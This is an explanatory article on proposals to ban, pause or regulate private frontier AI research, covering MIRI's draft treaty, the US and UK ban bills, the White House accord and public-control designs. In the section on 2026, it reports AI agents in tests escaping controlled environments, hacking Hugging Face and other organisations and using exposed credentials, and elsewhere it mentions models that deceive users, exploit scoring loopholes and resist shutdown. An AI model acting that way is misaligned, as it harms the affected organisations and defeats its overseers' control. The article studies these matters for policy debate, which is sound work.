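# Global bans and local rules for private AI research

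## What is being proposed and whom it would bind

Proposals to restrict private research on artificial intelligence (AI) range from a worldwide ban on building the most powerful systems to state and city laws on particular uses of AI. Private research here means research run by companies, universities and individuals rather than governments or international bodies. Most of the debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability in nearly all domains.

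How much a rule forbids is independent of how widely it applies, though people in this debate tend to merge the two questions. For example, a single country can ban something within its borders, and a treaty can impose a small duty on the whole world.

Four recurring terms describe how much a rule forbids. A ban prohibits an activity by law, and no one can get permission for it while the ban lasts. A moratorium is a ban meant to end, either on a date or when a stated condition is met. A licence regime prohibits the activity except with a regulator's permission. A targeted rule places a duty or limit on a particular practice, product or risk and leaves the rest of the activity legal. In American politics, "moratorium" has also had a nearly opposite meaning. The ten-year "moratorium" that the US Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 would have frozen state laws about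 AI without restricting AI itself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A rule that one nation, state or city makes is local, because it binds only those under that government's jurisdiction. Even a large nation's laws are local in this sense.

| | City or state | Nation | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban** | Illinois forbids the use of AI to provide therapy (2025) | UK bill against superintelligence (proposed, 2026) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
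| **Moratorium** | St. Charles, Missouri: no new data centres for a year (2025) | US pause on training the largest models until a new department has written rules (proposed, 2026) | Halt to commercial whaling (since 1986) |
| **Licence** | California permits for testing driverless cars | US export licences for advanced AI chips | International Seabed Authority contracts for exploring the deep seabed |
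| **Targeted rule** | New York City bias audits for hiring software (2021) | China's duty to label AI-generated content (2025) | Sulphur limit on ships' fuel (2020) |

All four entries in the last column come from other fields, because no AI rule in force binds the whole world. Even for these, "world" is approximate, since a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Norway, for example, objected to the whaling moratorium and still hunts whales.

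Illinois has outlawed one use of AI but left AI research untouched. Towns that restrict data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, don't ban research either, and a company refused in one town can train its model elsewhere. About 45 data-centre measures were on local ballots in November 2026 and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to tracking cited by Tom's Hardware and relayed in Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Voters complained mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

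### Training, chips and thresholds

A modern AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set these numbers through training. They start with random numbers, have the model predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments, and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch to reduce the error. They usually then train the model further by rewarding it for success at tasks (reinforcement learning) or by adjusting it on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). The finished model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

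Producing the file takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each one a single addition or multiplication, and they estimate the total for a training run with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments, or tokens, that the model learns from. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A leading AI chip of that period performed perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy 10,000 such chips for about a month.

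Lawmakers use compute thresholds, which apply legal rules once training reaches a set number of operations, because a developer can estimate that number before training begins. The US ban bill would apply its pause to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the head of a new federal department would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The FRONTIER Act, a milder House bill on transparency, audits and incident reports, starts at 10²⁶. The Llama model from 2024 meets the first threshold but not the second. Some drafters also consider the developer's size. A failed Utah bill, HB 286, also began at 10²⁶ but kept its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes.

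Governments can also exert control through the chips, since they are physical objects and only a few firms, the largest of which is Nvidia, design the best ones. The United States already licenses exports of advanced chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites records that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then.

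### Research, deployment and who does them

Research covers designing, training and testing a model, while deployment means putting it to use, for example by offering it to the public. Draft laws increasingly name each stage. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the text behind the British proposal, would prohibit "development, deployment, and operation" of superintelligence. The American pause would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning the systems it covers, and from deploying those they had not yet released.

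Existing law mostly applies after the research stage. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reports that in September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the British laws that might apply to AI focus on its users rather than its designers. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports the committee's statement that developers deal with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily, and that no British regulator can test a model before release or block a dangerous one from being released.

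Most frontier research is private because companies can raise the money for it. Investors pay for chips, data centres and staff because they expect products and further breakthroughs. Universities study AI models closely but can seldom afford to train one at the frontier, and governments have mostly bought AI, tested it and controlled exports. A rule about private frontier research would therefore directly bind the few companies that make up nearly all of the field. Banning their frontier research would come close to banning all of it, unless a government took over the work, which would require the staff, chips and models those companies now have.

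### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped a controlled environment for testing their hacking skills and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models were working as agents, taking actions on computers by themselves over many steps. OpenAI's review later found that they had also used publicly exposed credentials on other services. OpenAI's rival Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and discovered that its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes both companies' accounts. Meta reported similar incidents, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

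The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during tests, so a rule that applied only once a company released a product would not have covered them, though ordinary laws against hacking might have. This is probably the best reason to consider regulating research as well as deployment. It is less clear how far the incidents support a ban. Anthropic attributed its incident to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner that left a supposedly closed environment connected to the internet, not to a deliberate attempt by the models to get out. A targeted rule on how companies isolate their tests could address that problem, but the OpenAI incident is harder to explain as a setup error.

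After the incidents, industry leaders began to ask for a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a September essay that he worried AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the essay, LBC reported.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text sets out four layers of control:

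1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

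Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The text names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the text as saying that, in time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The table omits the accord because it has no legal force, but its first layer covers training as well as deployment, unlike most existing law.

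The title has caused some confusion because, on the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The phrase can now refer to ordinary software in official American usage, whereas the ban bills use it for systems that match or surpass human beings or could overpower them.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

No global ban on AI research is in force. At the United Nations in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Trump spoke there the next day and rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risks.

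Bills in the United States and Britain propose bans. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that both American bills are in committee and that Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced one of them, plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January. The Democrats won both chambers in November, but President Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks that would be hard to achieve at present levels of concern, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a commentary that favours stronger rules. Trump's Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. The British government declined to support the ban bill but left room for narrower measures on national security, Figueiredo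 (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Bills from individual members rarely become law in Britain without the government's help.

The rules that do bind developers are national or local, except for the European Union's AI Act, which also stops at the bloc's border. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute, and the states have written much of the regulation there. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group has an interest in making the number sound large, and the count shows little about how many of the bills affect frontier research.

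### The three main positions

Supporters of a worldwide ban want every country to forbid the development of superintelligence, often starting with national bans. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the UK should ban it at home and then gather a coalition of states to ban it globally. Supporters of public control would forbid private frontier research but let a state or international project continue it, an arrangement known as a public monopoly. Supporters of targeted rules would keep private research legal and have nations, states and cities regulate particular practices, products and risks.

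Many people favour some mixture of these. The American ban bill, as summarised in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced systems, federal review of models after that, and a policy of seeking international agreements. Aguirre asks every country to require licences before development and again before release, make companies and executives liable, and halt a few capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, divides the work by level of government. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel in Washington he wanted states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government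 to handle the catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

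## The case for a worldwide ban

Supporters of a worldwide ban think a superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape human control and could kill everyone, no matter who built it. They also think no company or country can prevent this by stopping only its own work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, make the starkest case for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a treaty against superintelligence in an essay for Persuasion, an online magazine.

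Some people who are less certain of disaster also want a prohibition. In October 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement against developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". The supporters Miotti lists include Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, Steve Bannon, who advised Trump, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The prohibition would be a moratorium, since it would end once both conditions were met. The statement leaves open who would decide when they had been met.

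### The argument

Miotti expects a superintelligence to be an agent able to pursue its own objectives and overpower any country's security forces, unlike nuclear weapons, which people decide whether to use. MIRI's governance team shares this fear and has drafted a treaty in response. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe two ways such a system could cause extinction. It might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. In either case, distance from the laboratory would not protect people, so every country has a stake in what the others build.

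Supporters of a ban also argue that nobody knows how to control such a system. Engineers can't open a trained model and write a goal into it. Miotti cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside the models. Scher and colleagues point to failures on easier problems. Users can still get models to break their developers' rules with carefully worded inputs, known as jailbreaks. Models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in how their work is scored, despite developers' efforts to prevent this.

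These failures are real, but they are evidence about today's models. Predicting extinction from them also requires believing that a more powerful system's faults would include goals hostile or indifferent to people, and that its developers wouldn't find and repair those faults in time. Yudkowsky and Soares believe both. Some AI companies hope to avoid the problem by having AI systems do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while systems strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to trust. Their argument is a sound reason not to rely on the companies' plan, though it doesn't prove that the plan would fail.

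A ban could be justified without certainty that AI will cause a catastrophe. A 10% chance that everyone dies means about 800 million expected deaths, and governments already regulate nuclear power and other industries to prevent far less likely disasters. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences thought there was at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Such figures are guesses, since nobody has a record of predicting such events. Even a 1% chance would mean about 80 million expected deaths, but that justifies a ban only if the ban would work and wouldn't create similarly large dangers.

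Competition is another reason for a worldwide ban. Even if every developer would prefer that all of them stop, each one loses by stopping alone, because its rivals carry on and the danger remains. Elon Musk has suggested that he joined the race because it would go on without him. Countries are in the same position. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the US and China paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. These figures, from 2025, measure how long others would need to reach the current frontier, not how far that frontier is from superintelligence.

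Supporters of a ban argue against waiting until the danger is clearer. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, they say, so the first clear sign of danger might come too late. They also think that monitoring will get harder. For now, nearly all of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. But better algorithms and chips will reduce the number of chips that frontier training needs, perhaps within a few years to a level that governments can't track. After the hacking incidents of the summer, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

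If these premises are right, a rule that leaves out any capable company or state will eventually fail. But the case for a ban also requires that governments be able to detect and stop violations. Most of MIRI's draft is about how they would do this.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council, which they could later enlarge. A technical body under the Council would run the monitoring. The Council would act only by consensus, so either country could block a decision. The Council could also amend the treaty without a vote of the other members.

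The central rule limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model:

- Below 10²² operations, developers need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must report the run beforehand, give inspectors access to the code and data, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both consent in writing.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.

Under a separate limit, nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to further train a model that already exists when the treaty takes effect. The draft uses computation as a stand-in for a model's abilities, although it presents limiting those abilities directly as preferable.

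The upper limit is low. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 took 38 times as much computation, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models. The technical body could also authorise larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, so the draft works more like a licence regime than a ban for these narrow systems.

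To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Within 120 days, each member would locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and make sure it was in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy them.

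The figure of 16 chips comes from the training limits. The time that a training run takes is roughly:

t = C ÷ (n × r × u)

Here C is the number of operations, n the number of chips, r the peak speed of each chip and u the share of that speed the developer achieves. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, a small unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would reach the monitored range (10²² operations) in about a week but would need about two years to break the ban (10²⁴). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

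Inspectors at the declared facilities would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods moves far more data between chips than ordinary use does. Controls built into the chips might eventually replace some inspectors, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions are probably two to five years away. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

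The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the Executive Council must first approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it. MIRI's draft partly makes up for the veto by giving both countries all of the monitoring data and encouraging each to spy on the other. The veto is still a serious weakness, because these are the two countries best able to run a large secret project.

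### Limits on research and on governments

A limit on computation loses force as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a model that once took C₀ operations would take:

C = C₀ ÷ 3ᵗ

At that rate, a developer could match the 2024 Llama model using 10²⁴ operations after about 3.3 years, and using 10²² after about 7.5 years, few enough for 16 chips to perform in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold. Entirely different approaches to AI might need far fewer chips.

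Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research as well. It covers four kinds of work:

1. Methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
2. Ways of spreading training across scattered sites or otherwise evading the limits.
3. Better techniques for manufacturing AI chips.
4. Faster or more efficient chip designs.

The technical body would classify each restricted topic as either prohibited or controlled (legal but monitored). Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities, though it may be hard to separate research that does from research that doesn't. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they support it here because a limit on chips without a limit on algorithms would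 gradually stop working.

Research is harder to inspect than a data centre, so the draft relies on monitoring people. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Monitoring those hundreds seems feasible. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention.

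The rules bind governments as well as companies. Each member promises not to develop superintelligence itself, and the training limits apply to its own laboratories. Military and intelligence data centres could have less intrusive inspections, but the treaty doesn't exempt them. Governments are included because, if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it is no safer in a government laboratory than in a private one. A government project might come later. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the ban include a globally monitored government project and a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems.

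Enforcement would begin with sanctions, visa bans and similar pressure. If those failed, members could hack a project to sabotage it, seize its chips or attack its data centres, even if the country responsible had not joined the treaty. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate, but a country outside the treaty would have made no such promise. The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence, but this is also open to dispute, because Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence when "an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers reject pre-emptive strikes. Scher and colleagues describe force as a last resort but think the threat of it is essential. That threat makes the treaty much riskier than inspections alone would be, especially if the violator had nuclear weapons.

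A country could withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence, so the ban would in effect still apply to it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures may fail, since North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

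### The American and British bills

Legislators' bills so far are far less detailed than MIRI's draft, and each could bind only one country. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September.

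The summary by Sanders and Casar defines an AI system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the version unveiled later in the month as covering AI that exceeds human cognition. A ban that includes AI that only matches people would take effect much sooner than one limited to AI that exceeds them.

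The bill would also forbid systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Some models already deceive users, so a court that read this provision literally might apply it to products on sale today.

The bill would only pause the development of other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one. The department would also monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway.

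People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a firm to dissolve and cancels its charter. The ban covers any "person or entity", but that phrase does not make clear whether federal agencies would count.

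The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements and would make preventing superintelligence abroad a goal of American policy, partly through export controls. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home before such an agreement exists. Supporters of a ban can't easily dismiss this objection, because MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. A domestic law might still help in negotiations, since other governments have little reason to stop their companies while American ones continue.

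Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that the current path would most likely end in an "existential catastrophe". Their support shows that some people inside the companies are concerned, but not how many. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a verifiable deal between the US and China, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban and called for a "more measured approach".

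Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders argued for the bill again in a Senate floor speech after the midterm elections. Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a ban based on ControlAI's text. The law would affect at least one leading developer, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but a company could move the work abroad. Supporters therefore see the bill mainly as a first step towards a coalition of countries. Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned of extinction and called for binding limits on superintelligence, but some of them want something short of a ban.

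### Is the danger overstated?

A reply to Miotti in Persuasion rejects the argument's premises. It argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity on which a machine could overtake people, that computers have long helped to write better programs without setting off runaway self-improvement, and that AI systems don't develop goals of their own. It also argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it.

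The point about intelligence is reasonable, but it doesn't weaken the case for a ban much. A system could be dangerous without being better than people at everything, if it was good enough at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapon design. MIRI's draft avoids the problem by defining superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The reply argues that nearly all real processes of self-improvement eventually stop. This is probably true of AI too, but it doesn't show where AI would stop. A system that levelled off far above human ability would still be dangerous. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has said it is hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

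The claim about goals is harder to settle. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they may have been pursuing their assigned task by unauthorised means, which is different from inventing a new goal and very different from trying to harm people. But a much more capable system could do great damage by pursuing its task in this way.

The reply also suggests that AI has become easier to understand because users can read a chatbot's "thinking" as it works. But the model generates that text too, so it may not accurately describe the calculations behind an answer.

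The reply supports government standards, independent testing, and required approval for at least the more powerful systems. Its disagreement with Miotti is largely about whether the danger remaining under these rules is great enough to forbid those systems altogether.

### What a ban would cost

An AI that can help design a virus may also help design a vaccine. The reply to Miotti makes this point and adds that advanced AI might protect people from asteroids, climate change and the collapse of food supplies. A ban could prevent these uses along with the dangerous ones.

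Supporters of a ban answer that existing models and specialised research would remain available. Casar said that his bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Scher and colleagues concede more. They accept that their treaty would mean giving up beneficial capabilities, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead in AI. They also think the halt might have to last for decades. Later progress could not help people who died in that time of diseases that better AI might have cured. The best answer is that extinction would be permanent and would kill those people too, but how far this outweighs the loss depends on how likely extinction is.

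The promise to leave existing models in use has also become less secure. When MIRI's team wrote the draft in 2025, they judged that existing models couldn't do much to help create superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on training. Models have since become more capable. Miotti's essay in Persuasion quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. If models that strong remain available, a treaty might have to control what people do with them, which Scher and colleagues regard as much harder than detecting new training. Each year of delay therefore makes it more likely that a ban would have to restrict products people already use.

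### Secret projects

A government or company might sign the treaty and train a forbidden model in secret. Intelligence agencies could look for its data centre in satellite images and power records, or compare chip sales with the register. How well this would work depends on the size of the project. The second column below gives the judgement of Scher and colleagues. The times are calculated with the formula above, again assuming that the chips run at half their peak speed.

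| H100 chips in the hidden cluster | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Fairly high | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Low | 4 months | 32 years |

Large clusters lose some speed in practice, so the upper rows are optimistic. Even so, a cluster of 1,000 chips might escape notice and pass the treaty's limit in under two weeks. It would take far longer to match the largest recent training runs. The treaty would probably catch a project that tried to reach superintelligence by scaling up known methods. It would be less likely to catch a small group that had found a much more efficient method, which is another reason for the restrictions on research.

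Scher and colleagues hope that insiders would report what satellites missed. Their draft treaty cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence whistleblowers and offers asylum to them and their families. A secret project with hundreds of staff would run a much higher risk of exposure this way than a handful of loyal researchers inside a military base, particularly if some of the staff feared what they were building. Scher and colleagues admit that they can't predict how well this would work, and that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

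Miotti argues that no country has an interest in building something that could overpower its own government. Governments would be less likely to cheat on a ban if they all believed this. But a leader who thought engineers could control a superintelligence would see it as an enormous prize, and would have more to gain from cheating while rivals obeyed the ban.

### Would the United States and China sign?

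The United States and China would not agree to a halt at present. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported, and that the United States intended to keep its lead over China. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they don't claim that the treaty they propose is politically possible yet.

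They propose to get there in stages. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential information about their data centres and warn each other before large training runs. They would test inspections and negotiate limits only later. Several of the early steps would be useful even without a ban, because they would make each side less likely to mistake the other's AI project for preparation for an attack.

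Miotti compares doubts about a treaty to earlier doubts about nuclear non-proliferation, and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the non-proliferation treaty took effect only in 1970, deterrence may explain much of the restraint, and several countries built nuclear weapons anyway. A ban on superintelligence also has to meet a higher standard, since its supporters say a single violation could be fatal.

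Public fear may make negotiation easier. In a Politico poll that Giella cites, about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. It is uncertain how much of that fear would remain if a treaty put Chinese inspectors in American data centres and set a lasting limit on new models.

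## The case for moving frontier research into public hands

Many supporters of public control fear an uncontrolled superintelligence as much as supporters of a worldwide ban do, but they think frontier research can continue safely in public hands. MIRI's draft treaty would allow a government project after years of progress on alignment, while public-control plans would set one up at the start.

Their case has three premises: advanced AI is worth having, commercial competition makes it dangerous to pursue, and a single accountable project could pursue it more carefully. The first premise is the least disputed, since even MIRI's team concedes that a halt would deprive people of useful capabilities.

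Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce, argued for the second premise in the Financial Times in April 2023. He urged companies to collaborate instead of competing and to accept some government oversight, according to Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). He wrote that it "felt deeply wrong" for a few private companies to make decisions that might affect every life on Earth.

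Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, explain how competition could make AI less safe. Giving a model internet access and more computing power makes it more useful, so a company that holds back for safety loses customers to one that doesn't. The companies' own safety policies don't remove this pressure. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, objected that that year's policies let a company break its own limits if it thought a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk.

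A project without competitors could pause for a year without losing customers. But public ownership doesn't guarantee that a project will take its time. The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had no commercial rivals and still worked as fast as it could, because its founders feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

### Four designs

Most of these plans are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The plans differ in who would own the project and what everyone else could still do.

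| Design | Owner | Who may join | What outsiders may not do | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multinational AGI Consortium** | Member governments, under a treaty | Any country | Train models above a compute threshold | All members |
| **CERN-style laboratory** | Member governments | Countries that help to pay for it | Nothing, if it copies CERN | Scientists in many countries, through shared data |
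| **National project** | One government | Its own staff and contractors | Whatever that government chooses to forbid | That government first |
| **Allied partnership** | The United States, its allies and companies | US allies and Western companies | Nothing by law, but they might be unable to buy the best chips | The United States first, then its partners |

Only the consortium includes a ban on private work. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the same limit MIRI later chose. Members would make cloud-computing companies block larger training runs and would withhold advanced chips from countries that did not join. The plan resembles the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. Miotti adds a second, lower threshold. Private developers could train a model between the two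 thresholds only after giving a regulator evidence that it was safe.

The consortium would start with models like GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, and look for designs that people could understand and keep within limits. It would move slowly to more capable models if it could prove that a new design was safe, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Every member could have the consortium's discoveries, because sharing one with another country costs almost nothing.

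The plan depends on proving that advanced systems are safe, which Miotti concedes experts don't yet know how to do. As possible evidence, he suggests showing that jailbreaking a model would cost more than $100,000, but this would reveal little about what the model might do on its own. If nobody finds a better test, the consortium must either stop roughly where it started, which would make the plan a ban in practice, or accept weaker evidence and take the risk the plan was meant to avoid.

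Secrecy would also limit what members received. A safer design might achieve the same ability with a smaller model, and anyone who learned the method could apply it to a larger one. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose that the consortium vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, and threaten prison for staff who leak secrets. Most members would receive the consortium's products without much of the knowledge behind them, and would have to trust a laboratory they couldn't fully inspect.

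Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether governments would agree to any of this. Under Miotti's timetable, most of the major AI powers would have signed a treaty within a year of the British AI safety summit in November 2023, but none did.

"CERN for AI" is a looser label. Miotti uses it for the consortium and the ban together, but CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has no legal monopoly. Several member countries chose to close their own laboratories and send the money and staff to CERN. Frazier (2024) explains in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* that each of the 23 members has one vote, pays according to its national income and gets no guarantee that the money will return to its own economy. CERN's founding convention keeps it out of military work.

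An AI laboratory on these terms would compete with private companies, which could carry on as before. Frazier doubts that governments would give it enough resources to compete. Governments could find little in particle physics to sell or turn into weapons, so they lost little by sharing it. They want to sell AI and make weapons with it, so they would probably keep their best chips, data and researchers at home.

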